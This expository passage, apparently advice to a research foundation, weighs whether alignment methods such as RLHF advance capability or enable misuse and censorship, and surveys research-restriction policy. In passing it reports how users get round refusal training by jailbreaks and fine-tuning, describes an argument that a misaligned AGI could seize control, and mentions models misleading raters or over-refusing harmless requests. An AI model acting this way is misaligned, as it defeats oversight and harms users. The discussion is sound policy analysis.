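Ren and colleagues reply that norms like this rule have historically been weak because later researchers easily ignore them. For example, early work on how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures used measures that controlled for general ability, but later work moved towards measures that didn't. They also cite BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions give enough context for a definite answer, and its creators clearly presented these as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. This part of the test has a capabilities correlation of 76.8%, but Google DeepMind still reported it as a safety measure. Ren and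 colleagues argue that once a benchmark becomes popular, developers have a strong incentive to raise their scores by any means, including by making the model more capable. They prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, as RMS calibration error does by leaving out the refinement term.

This argument is strong for public rankings, where anyone can enter any model. It is weaker for a foundation, which can make the comparison a condition of the grant. It also doesn't justify classifying a method by a benchmark's correlation with capability, because it concerns how people will use the benchmark, not what a particular method did to a model.

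Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to make fixed-model comparisons on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. For each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, and applied each one to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored each result, and the agents used the scores to plan their next attempts.

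The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

For example, training that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean multiplies the shares together and takes a root, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark score did not improve.

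Several rules made it harder to pass off a more capable model as a safer one. Each trained model was compared with the same model before training, so an agent couldn't gain anything by switching to a better model. Agents also couldn't train on answers from a stronger model. In the RLVR experiments, this kind of distillation had enlarged the range of problems models could solve. Chen and colleagues avoided benchmarks on which the model scored below 5% before training, because a score that low might reflect a lack of ability rather than bad behavior.

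For all ten failures, the top-ranked method improved the model's score on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. These results are good evidence that the training changed more than the answers to particular test questions.

### What the capability check can miss

Chen and colleagues checked every method for damage to general capability, using 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each score and rejected a method if the trained model's interval lay entirely below the untrained model's on any of the three.

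With samples of this size, a method can reduce capability considerably and still pass. A model that answers 70% of 200 questions correctly has a confidence interval of about plus or minus 6 points. The other model's interval is about as wide, so the two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are nearly 13 points apart. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points, and say the check "rules out a collapse" but does not certify that capability is unchanged.

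MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten reported methods, and GSM8K scores for seven. IFEval scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was small enough to pass, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 tries. The ten cases aren't fully independent, because they share the same prompts and some share a starting model, but a real loss in the ability to follow instructions is still the most likely explanation.

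The search may also favour methods with losses of this kind. The agents tried roughly 150 scored methods per failure, and those that passed the check were ranked by safety score alone. If some methods improve safety by weakening other abilities, the top-ranked method could well be one that causes most of the loss the check allows.

Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would make the check more sensitive without adding prompts. Suppose that, out of 200 prompts, the untrained model succeeds on 20 where the trained one fails, and the reverse happens on 4. The net loss is 8 points, so the method passes the current check. But if training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.15% of the time. If the foundation compared only overall scores, it would need about 4,000 questions to measure a difference to within 2 points.

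Larger samples wouldn't reveal abilities that the three benchmarks don't cover. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm unmeasured capabilities, which could include programming or working in another language. The scoring can also conceal a loss. The MMLU scoring program checks only which of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability as its next token. A model that had learned to refuse ordinary chemistry questions could therefore keep its MMLU score while becoming useless to a chemistry student. In later experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues did reject methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests. GSM8K gives credit for a single answer, so it wouldn't detect the fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues found with RLVR.

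The check also flags only losses. A method that raised MMLU by 15 points would pass, which makes sense if the aim is to keep a model useful. A foundation worried about capability spillover would need to check for gains too, and to report the size of any change with its margin of error instead of a pass or fail.

The foundation would also have to decide which tests count as capability tests, and studies disagree. Chen and colleagues use IFEval as a capability check, and Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists both IFEval and GPQA under general capability. Ren and colleagues examine IFEval among their safety evaluations, and GPQA as a benchmark that researchers use for scalable oversight. The applicants' method trains a model to write summaries of the requested length, which is very close to what IFEval tests. The method might raise the model's IFEval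 score by ten points and leave its MMLU and GSM8K scores unchanged. The foundation would then record a gain in alignment with no spillover if it had listed IFEval as an alignment test, but a gain in capability if it had listed IFEval with the other two. The foundation should settle the list of tests before it sees the results, as it should with the list of goals in the nested-set definition.

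## How alignment methods can advance capability or serve misuse

If tests show that an alignment method also raised a model's general ability, the foundation will want to know why, so it can judge whether its next grant will do the same. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated blog post that encourages researchers to work on capabilities and alignment at once, calls RLHF the most prominent example of such spillover. It also lists scalable oversight and interpretability among the topics that serve both goals. Each of the three advances capability in a different way.

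### Routes from alignment work to capability

RLHF helps largely by keeping a model on its task. A pretrained model that can write a polite reply may still start writing something else, and on long tasks such lapses add up. If RLHF cuts lapses from one step in ten to one in a hundred, the chance of completing ten steps without a lapse rises from 35% to 90%, even if the model is no more skilled at any single step.

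Scalable oversight improves training data by helping people judge work that is hard to check. Suppose a rater compares two long programs, one with a hidden bug, and picks the correct one 60% of the time. With a second model pointing out possible flaws, the rater picks the correct one 90% of the time. Under the usual formula for reward models, the correct program's lead in reward grows from 0.4 to 2.2, so training much more strongly favours programs that work over programs that only look right. This is alignment, because the operator wanted working programs, but it also makes the model a better programmer.

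Interpretability can reveal that a model has information it isn't using. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 factual questions correctly, but researchers find that its internal activity indicates the right answer to 75. They then alter that activity while the model runs so that it gives all 75 right answers. A safety researcher could describe the 15 extra correct answers as a gain in honesty, and a product manager as a gain in accuracy.

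In the comments on *Alignment versus AI Alignment*, Flint remarks that alignment takes clarity and that clarity raises capability, which suggests why this overlap is common. To correct a system's aim, people need a precise statement of the goal and some understanding of how the system pursues it. Both also help them find whatever is slowing the system down. But language models became far more capable through larger size and more data, while nobody had a clear account of what they were aiming at. If developers need clarity for alignment but not for capability, a gain in clarity may help alignment more, even though it helps both.

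### What InstructGPT gained

The best-known case is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 models of three sizes on answers written by contractors, then applied RLHF using the contractors' rankings of other answers. They then had contractors compare the models' answers to requests from customers whose data they had excluded from training.

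The contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The two main rounds of training for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did. If capability means usefulness to users, that was a large capability gain.

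If capability includes latent ability, the gain looks much smaller. GPT-3 could already answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, but it needed more careful prompting. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prompt containing examples of good behaviour. When GPT-3 was given the chosen prompt, the contractors' preference for the largest InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%, and InstructGPT's lead in reward-model points fell from 1.7 to 0.9. Two hours of work on a prompt therefore removed about half of that lead. A better prompt might have removed more, so the comparison can't show whether the rest was new ability.

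*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) shows the difference between preference and ability more clearly. It tested whether models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. An InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the largest GPT-3 and 35.6% for the largest InstructGPT. This is one narrow task, but it shows that raters can prefer a small model's answers overall even when the large model is far better at some tasks.

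RLHF even lowered the models' scores on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax", and they removed most of it by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the RLHF stage.

| What counts as capability | Main evidence | Verdict on the training |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to people | Raters prefer the small InstructGPT to a model over 100 times its size | Large gain |
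| What the model can be brought to do | A good prompt gives GPT-3 about half of the improvement | At least half brought out, the rest uncertain |
| Scores on public benchmarks | Several fall, then mostly recover | Slight loss |

"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" lists writing a summary in a specified number of sentences among the things InstructGPT still did badly.

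### The dispute over RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers, investing more in aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones. People worried about dangerous AI can take this as a reason that safety researchers should have left RLHF alone, since a more useful product attracts money, which speeds up development. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, responds to this criticism and defends his decision to do the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023).

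He argues mainly that researchers need a basic solution before they can study how it fails. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in its deeper problems, such as the risk that a model might learn to mislead the people who rate it. With a working system, researchers can try to produce that failure and examine it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical parts.

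Christiano doubts that the work sped up AI very much, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to accelerate it, and because he thought simpler methods, such as imitating good answers, worked nearly as well. He also objects to slowing AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, which he compares to opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public will dislike taxes more. He thinks such a delay would partly reverse itself, since people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest faster once they noticed. In a footnote he added much later, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

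A commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* found this hard to accept just after the success of ChatGPT, which the commenter thought differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. The commenter argued that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter added that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which had many of the same staff.

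Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant, was easy to try, and showed the public how far language models had already come. He expected that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The InstructGPT results partly support this. Fine-tuning on written answers alone beat GPT-3 with its best prompt, but adding RLHF improved the results further.

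The two came closer to agreeing once they discussed total investment. The commenter estimated that AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2% to 5%. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks, mostly because the extra money would go more directly towards advanced AI than most investment does. Neither had much evidence for these figures.

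The commenter later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, as evidence that RLHF mattered. Sydney seemed to have had supervised training without RLHF, and the commenter thought its aggressive behaviour made it commercially unviable. This is suggestive, but the account of Sydney's training was an outsider's guess. Sydney also read web pages that hostile users could fill with misleading text, so comparing it with ChatGPT doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

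### Comparing the gains on each side

A result can speed up dangerous AI and still be worth having if it speeds up alignment more. This is the idea of differential progress. Suppose dangerous systems are T_c months away and a reliable way to align them is T_a months away. If a result saves c months of capability work and a months of alignment work, then

new gap = (T_a − a) − (T_c − c) = old gap + c − a

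A paper narrows the gap between alignment and capability whenever it saves alignment researchers more time than it saves capability researchers. If alignment is 24 months behind, and a paper saves alignment researchers six months and capability researchers two, the gap falls to 20 months.

In the disagreement over RLHF, the commenter attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make c at least four to eight weeks, while Christiano put the acceleration from his own work at a few days. On either estimate, RLHF narrowed the gap if it saved alignment researchers six months, but even a few days of acceleration was a loss if it saved them nothing. So the size of the acceleration may matter less than whether training on human judgements can lead to a solution for very advanced systems. Christiano thinks it can, with improvements, but he grants that if the whole approach is impractical,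 most of the benefits he claims aren't real.

The formula leaves out two things that affect how a grant should be judged. The first is what would have happened without the grant. If another laboratory would have published the same method three months later, neither a nor c can be more than three months. Christiano thought it was increasingly certain that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. A defender who uses this argument to discount the harm of RLHF must also discount its benefits.

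The formula also gives every month equal weight. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. On that view, losing a month in 2018 does less harm than losing one just before such systems arrive. The commenter's worry about a race is a reason to give early months more weight, because a race brings in more companies and may make regulation harder for years afterwards.

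Christiano also rejects the assumption that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. He wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as a model that seems to know something but doesn't tell its users. The foundation could ask for that argument along with rough values of a and c. The values would be guesses, but they should still help a team notice a large imbalance, such as a method it expects to speed up chatbot companies by a year and alignment researchers by a week.

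### A method that works for any operator

A method could have no capability spillover and still be dangerous if misused. Training a model to follow instructions better increases its aimability but doesn't help anyone choose a good goal.

InstructGPT's training made it better at doing what a prompt asked, whether the prompt asked for respectful or toxic text. When asked for respectful text, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues consider its tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation.

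The stakes rise with the power of the system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, apply the point to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that is better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. Their argument has four premises:

1. A misaligned AGI might well try to take control from humanity, because power helps with almost any goal.
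2. An aligned AGI would serve the people it is aligned with, who might use it to dominate everyone else.
3. Those people couldn't carry out such a plan with an AGI that didn't reliably pursue their goals.
4. Current alignment methods work for many different goals, so whoever controls a model can use them for bad ones.

They conclude that work on alignment probably lowers the risk of an AI takeover and raises the risk of catastrophic misuse.

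Some philosophers doubt that a misaligned AGI would seek power, because extreme power might bring little more benefit than moderate power, and a specialised approach might achieve a particular goal more efficiently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that taking control could be easy for a sufficiently superior system. They add that more power would always help with a goal that has no limit, such as maximising pleasure, and that an AGI could both use a specialised approach and seek power, just as people both drink water and see a doctor to stay alive.

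Another doubt is that an AGI might have no single goal, only habits that different situations trigger. The reply is that planning is so useful that any system worthy of the name AGI could plan. Some of the habits could also be dangerous, because training selects habits that work. These replies make a takeover plausible but don't show how likely it is, and the two philosophers claim only that the argument deserves to be taken seriously.

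Whether an aligned AGI would serve domination depends on who it is aligned with. If its goals included the interests of everyone who matters morally, it would have no outsiders to harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore reject the view that alignment leads to misuse by definition. Whether it leads to misuse in practice is an empirical question, and their case is based mostly on how alignment methods work.

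RLHF rewards whatever the raters prefer. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, replaces most of the human ratings with a language model's judgements based on written principles, so changing the principles changes the result. Its developers acknowledged that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity and can, for example, make the model either more or less honest. These methods require different levels of access. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to trick it, but retraining it requires at least a fine-tuning service, and altering its internal activity requires access to the model itself.

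Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that training models to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably prevent misuse, because users regularly get around this training and a small amount of further fine-tuning can undo it. They argue that a model that had never learned to be helpful would be much less dangerous to begin with. This is convincing for plans with many steps, which need a system that keeps working towards the user's goal. It is weaker for single acts, because a partly aligned system might obey just long enough to help with one attack. They recognise this possibility, which would combine a high risk of misuse with little protection against takeover.

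They don't recommend giving up on alignment, which may be worth the extra misuse. They favour stronger governance and research on robustness, which makes a model's behaviour hard to change with hostile inputs. They also propose that technical alignment papers briefly assess whether the method makes dangerous misuse by irresponsible or malicious people more likely.

The foundation's applicants could write a useful one-page assessment. They could say who would be able to use the method and what access it requires, and test whether the trained model has also become more likely to follow unwelcome instructions, such as a request for a misleading summary. If obedience to those requests rises as much as obedience to instructions about length, the method has increased aimability in general. The foundation could still award the grant, but it would do so knowing about this effect.

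### Alignment methods in a censor's hands

The operator of a model may be the malicious party. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from describing a massacre. They worry that governments and the companies that train large models could use such techniques to withhold information, or to distort it without the user's knowledge.

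Developers can intervene at three stages. The examples come from news reports that Ball and Hackemann cite.

| Stage | What a censor can do | What it takes | Reported example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Remove documents about a subject | Control of the training data and enormous computing power | Chinese developers filter out material using lists of forbidden keywords |
| Later training | Reward approved answers and refusals | The model's weights and moderate to high computing power | China's internet regulator requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them political |
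| Use | Change the system prompt or block finished answers | Access to the running service and little computing power | The Chinese model Yi-large replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal |

Removing documents from the training data has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat what it wasn't trained on. The effect can also spread by accident to models trained elsewhere. Several studies found that Western models give more censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state censors have already filtered so much of the available text in that script. Changing a system prompt has a shallower effect but is quick. According to press reports, changes to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shifted its political answers, and it gave antisemitic answers after it was instructed to be more "politically incorrect".

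All alignment changes what a model will say, so Ball and Hackemann need a test to tell misuse from legitimate use. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest it. They accept that judgments in borderline cases, such as whether something is free speech or hate speech, will depend on the judge's culture.

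Critics could say that this exaggerates the role of alignment research. A government can ban foreign models, as China has done, and courts in liberal democracies limit what officials may demand. The reported cases show that operators use alignment methods for control, but not how much the research contributed. Keyword filters depend little on this research. There is a stronger case that it contributed to system prompts, because a one-line political instruction works only if developers have trained the model to follow instructions, and InstructGPT was an early step in that.

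Ball and Hackemann also complicate the advice to work on robustness. If a model resists every jailbreak, users can't get bomb-making instructions from it, but they also can't get history that their government has banned. Some people value jailbreaks for this reason, as they value VPNs that get around internet censorship. Robustness protects the rules that the operator chose, so it reduces misuse by users but can increase misuse by operators. Whether it reduces total misuse depends on which group is more dangerous.

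Even so, Ball and Hackemann don't call for a halt to alignment research. They cite reports of suicides linked to chatbots with poor or missing safeguards, and argue that criminals and terrorists would find unprotected models more useful. They expect alignment to become more necessary as AI acts with less supervision, and critical if AGI arrives. They want outside audits, tests that can detect censorship without the developer's help, and enough competing models that users can leave one they distrust. These measures suit their argument because they constrain operators without making models less safe. The measures will achieve least where a government controls both the auditors and the market, a problem Ball and Hackemann admit is unsolved.

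### Moral limits in the definition

A stricter definition of alignment doesn't avoid these problems. A model that faithfully serves a fraudster isn't aligned under Flint's definition, which refers to our true values, or under a definition that covers the interests of everyone who matters morally. But these definitions only change what we call the trained model. It still works just as well for the fraudster, and the training method is just as available to fraudsters.

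Moral limits matter in practice only if somebody trains them into a model, and whoever does so has to decide what the limits are. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked answers to requests from OpenAI's customers, following instructions from OpenAI's researchers. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues think it is impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences at once. So even if a definition of alignment includes everyone, somebody still has to decide whose interests give way when they conflict.

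Moving the decision to developers can still be an improvement. Suppose a service has ten million users and one in 100,000 wants help with something terrible. A limit that stops 95% of those 100 people leaves five. Auditors can also watch a handful of developers more easily than ten million users. But the limit doesn't stop the developers who wrote it, or a government that can give them orders, and either could do more damage than any one of the 100.

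Developers could in principle build a model that resists misuse by anyone, including themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think an AGI with that goal would often succeed. But many safety researchers want the opposite property, corrigibility, which lets people correct a system after building it. Anyone who can correct a system can also redirect it towards a bad goal. If developers give up that power to prevent misuse, they also can't fix a moral limit they got wrong.

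## Rules for restricting, exempting and publishing research

A foundation can judge applications case by case, but governments that restrict research need a rule that people can apply to strangers' projects, usually before anyone knows the results. US biologists have worked under such rules for more than a decade.

### Dangerous research in biology

In 2012 the US government adopted a policy on "dual-use research of concern" in the life sciences. The 2024 version, which the University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* quotes, covered research with foreseeable results that "could be directly misapplied" to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The researcher's field and motive didn't determine whether a project was covered, so a vaccine researcher with good intentions could be doing research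 of concern.

That version was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May the White House issued an executive order that gave its science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

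Research falls into the new policy's main category, "dangerous gain-of-function research", if it meets two conditions. First, it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, which include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or evade immunity, and recreating an extinct agent. Second, it could have significant negative consequences for society. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both conditions.

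Because of the word "seeks", a researcher's aim is now one of three ways to meet the first part. Someone who tries to make a virus spread more easily, in order to prepare a vaccine, meets it even if the experiment fails. Work without that aim also meets it if the virus turns out to spread more easily, or if there was a substantial risk that it would. A protective purpose doesn't exempt a project, but it can count in the project's favour, because under the policy reviewers should weigh possible contributions to vaccines and other countermeasures against the possible harm.

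The U.S. Government describes the change as a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. A list is easy to apply, but it doesn't cover a dangerous organism until someone adds it. A risk-based rule covers such an organism immediately but requires more judgement. Much of that judgement concerns a second category, "potential" dangerous research, where experts would expect one of the seven outcomes with a non-trivial likelihood. Agencies can fund such a project only after an independent body has reviewed both the project and a plan for changing the experiments so that they never become dangerous.

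The system relies heavily on honest reporting. Lead researchers must state in writing whether their project falls into either category, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. If it audited that many at random, a laboratory with three false answers would have about a 58% chance of having at least one of them audited (1 − 0.75³). An institution can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years for violations.

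Much of this system is not yet operating. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, keeps on hold the projects that officials had already flagged until the agency sets its own requirements. The policy allows 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to create the review body and 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to institutions.

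AI policy can't simply copy the seven outcomes. Making a virus more transmissible is rarely useful in itself, but making a model better at planning is useful for almost everything, so a ban on improving planning would cover much of the field. The biology policy also allows researchers to design a new pathogen on a computer, unless a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns is involved, and applies once somebody proposes to make the pathogen. Going from a design to a working system is much easier in AI, because anyone with the training code, the data and enough chips can run the training.

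### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The most detailed attempt to draw such a line for AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous. They define superintelligence as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prevent anyone from building it. No government has adopted the draft.

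The draft mainly limits computation. It prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations and puts those above 10^22 under inspection. But algorithms keep improving, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today will take 10^22 in about 4.2 years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest group that the draft leaves unmonitored, can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. A limit on computation alone would therefore stop working within a few years, so the draft also restricts research.

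Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or undermine inspections, and gives four examples:

1. Better methods for training general-purpose systems, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing power needed.
2. Methods for training across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities, or for evading the limits on computation.
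3. Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The second example, a method for spreading a training run over hundreds of small sites, fits neither alignment nor capability very well. It might not make any model more capable, but it would help people hide the training run.

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for particular tasks, is exempt from restriction as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. This is close to Ngo's category of applications research. A team that invented a far more efficient training algorithm for a crack detector would lose the exemption if the algorithm also worked for general-purpose models.

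A technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue under monitoring, and governments would have to make it available for review. Prohibited research would have to stop, and member states could not fund, teach or publish it. A Research Controls division with a representative from each member state would classify the four examples, which the draft leaves unclassified, and could revise the boundaries when circumstances change or researchers ask.

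The head of the technical body could move a boundary immediately in an emergency, because a single discovery can undo years of limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. The emergency change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. The United States and China, the council's first two members, would each have a veto.

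Article VIII has no exemption for alignment research. A separate article lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, but these concern the size of training runs. Under the same article, any run above 10^22 operations may use only techniques on an approved list. If Article VIII didn't restrict a new training method, alignment researchers could try it on a small model, but the method would have to be on the list before they could try it on a large one.

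Article VIII as worded would probably not prohibit the work of the foundation's applicants, because getting summaries to the right length hardly brings superintelligence closer. The commentary printed with the article is much broader and calls for the prohibition to cover all research that might increase the capabilities of AI systems. That would include most of the alignment methods whose spillover Ngo and others have described. Negotiators would have to choose between the two versions, and their choice would determine how much alignment research could continue.

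### What an inspector could see

A restriction does little if nobody can check whether people obey it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help with this checking, but leaves open which research to restrict. Some measures, such as interviews and rewards for whistleblowers, would mainly uncover secret projects. Others would let inspectors examine work at organisations they already know about.

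| What inspectors examine | What they could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Research plans filed in advance | A proposal close to a prohibited topic | Later uses of the results |
| Code for training on monitored chips | A training method that is new | Experiments on unmonitored chips |
| Requests to AI models, and the answers | A model designing prohibited experiments | Requests in disguise |
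| Test scores of new models | A rise in ability that nobody can explain | The cause of the rise |
| Papers before publication | Results that are too sensitive to release | Results that nobody submits |

The technique is easier to check than the other things a rule could refer to. Inspectors can see that code contains a new training algorithm, but nothing in the table directly shows why somebody did the work, and developers can call the same code a safety measure or a product improvement. Scher also warns that the later effects of research are hard to predict when a plan is filed.

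Techniques can escape notice while they are new. According to a study that Scher cites, developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft agreement leaves twice that much computing power unmonitored. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters to test them. Inspectors who reviewed every large training run for unfamiliar methods would miss the original experiment, but they could catch the technique when somebody tried to use it on monitored chips.

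A broad rule is easier to check than one with exemptions. If an agreement banned all new training, inspectors would only have to distinguish training a model from running one, and the two place different demands on the hardware. Distinguishing alignment training from capability training is far harder. RLHF and RLVR, for instance, can use nearly the same code. A rule that exempts alignment research would do less damage to science, but inspectors would be less sure that developers were complying.

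Requiring researchers to file plans in advance makes it clear who is at fault, even when predictions are poor. If an approved project later turns out to be prohibited, the reviewers made a mistake, whereas researchers who filed no plan broke a clear rule and can't claim they misunderstood the boundary.

### Free speech and classified research

In the United States, a ban on publishing certain AI research would face a constitutional challenge. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that it would be a "prior restraint", meaning a government order that blocks speech before it is published. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. To overcome the presumption, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

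The government failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a district judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published related material, so no higher court ruled on whether officials can treat privately developed nuclear ideas as secret from the moment they exist.

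An AI case would be harder to win than the 1979 hydrogen bomb case, because the bomb's destructive power was already well known. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, thought that AI had not yet caused the kind of destruction that would persuade a court, and that the standard might not cover speculative risks, even existential ones. They concluded that any scheme for classifying AI research should include provisions that could justify such a restraint.

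They expect courts to be more tolerant of a requirement to get a licence before releasing a model. The First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because they are instructions to a machine that nobody reads as an argument. It probably does protect the training algorithms, since engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with one another. Even if it protected models too, a licensing system could survive if it had clear standards, made prompt decisions, allowed appeals to a court, and required the government to justify refusals. So US officials might be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model but not its researchers from explaining how they trained it, whereas the draft agreement depends on stopping both.

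A law that banned publishing capability papers but exempted alignment papers would restrict speech based on its subject, and courts require such laws to serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly tailored to it. The exemption would help make the law narrower because it would leave more speech unrestricted. But the government would also have to explain to a judge which papers count as alignment, using a standard clear enough for researchers to follow.

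The biology policy avoids some of these difficulties by tying its prohibitions to federal funding. According to a footnote, stopping privately funded research would take further legislation. The same approach would reach fewer of the relevant people in AI, because private companies pay for most work on the largest models.

### Keeping results secret by choice

Researchers can also withhold results without being ordered to. Mark and Scher write that physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began doing so before the US government imposed secrecy, because they feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb. Probably the most important paper they withheld reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists measured the same property incorrectly and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

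The paper reported a basic measurement of a common element, and a censor checking it against a list of weapon designs would have let it through. Szilard's colleagues recognised the danger because they knew what a reactor needed. The episode also shows the usual drawback of secrecy, which is that errors go uncorrected. The physicists wanted the German error to survive, and it did because nobody published the correct figure. An alignment researcher's error can survive in the same way if colleagues never see the work.

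MIRI adopted a similar policy in 2018, announcing that most of its new results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit for safety. Its researchers were working on alignment, but they thought that a real advance in understanding might also help people build more powerful systems. Under the policy, the person who wants to publish a result has to justify publishing it, and nobody has to decide whether it counts as alignment or capability.

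Anthropic's essay *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) sorts the company's research into three areas. "Capabilities" work aims to make AI better at any task, and Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish this work, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. "Alignment capabilities" covers new methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless, including RLHF and Constitutional AI. "Alignment science" covers research into whether models really are aligned and whether alignment methods work, including interpretability.

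The middle area is sensible because some alignment work builds better systems. But research is sorted by its aim, so a method in the middle area can still help competitors a great deal. InstructGPT's training would belong there, so a company that withheld only its capabilities work would have published it. Outsiders also can't check how a company sorts the work it keeps secret.

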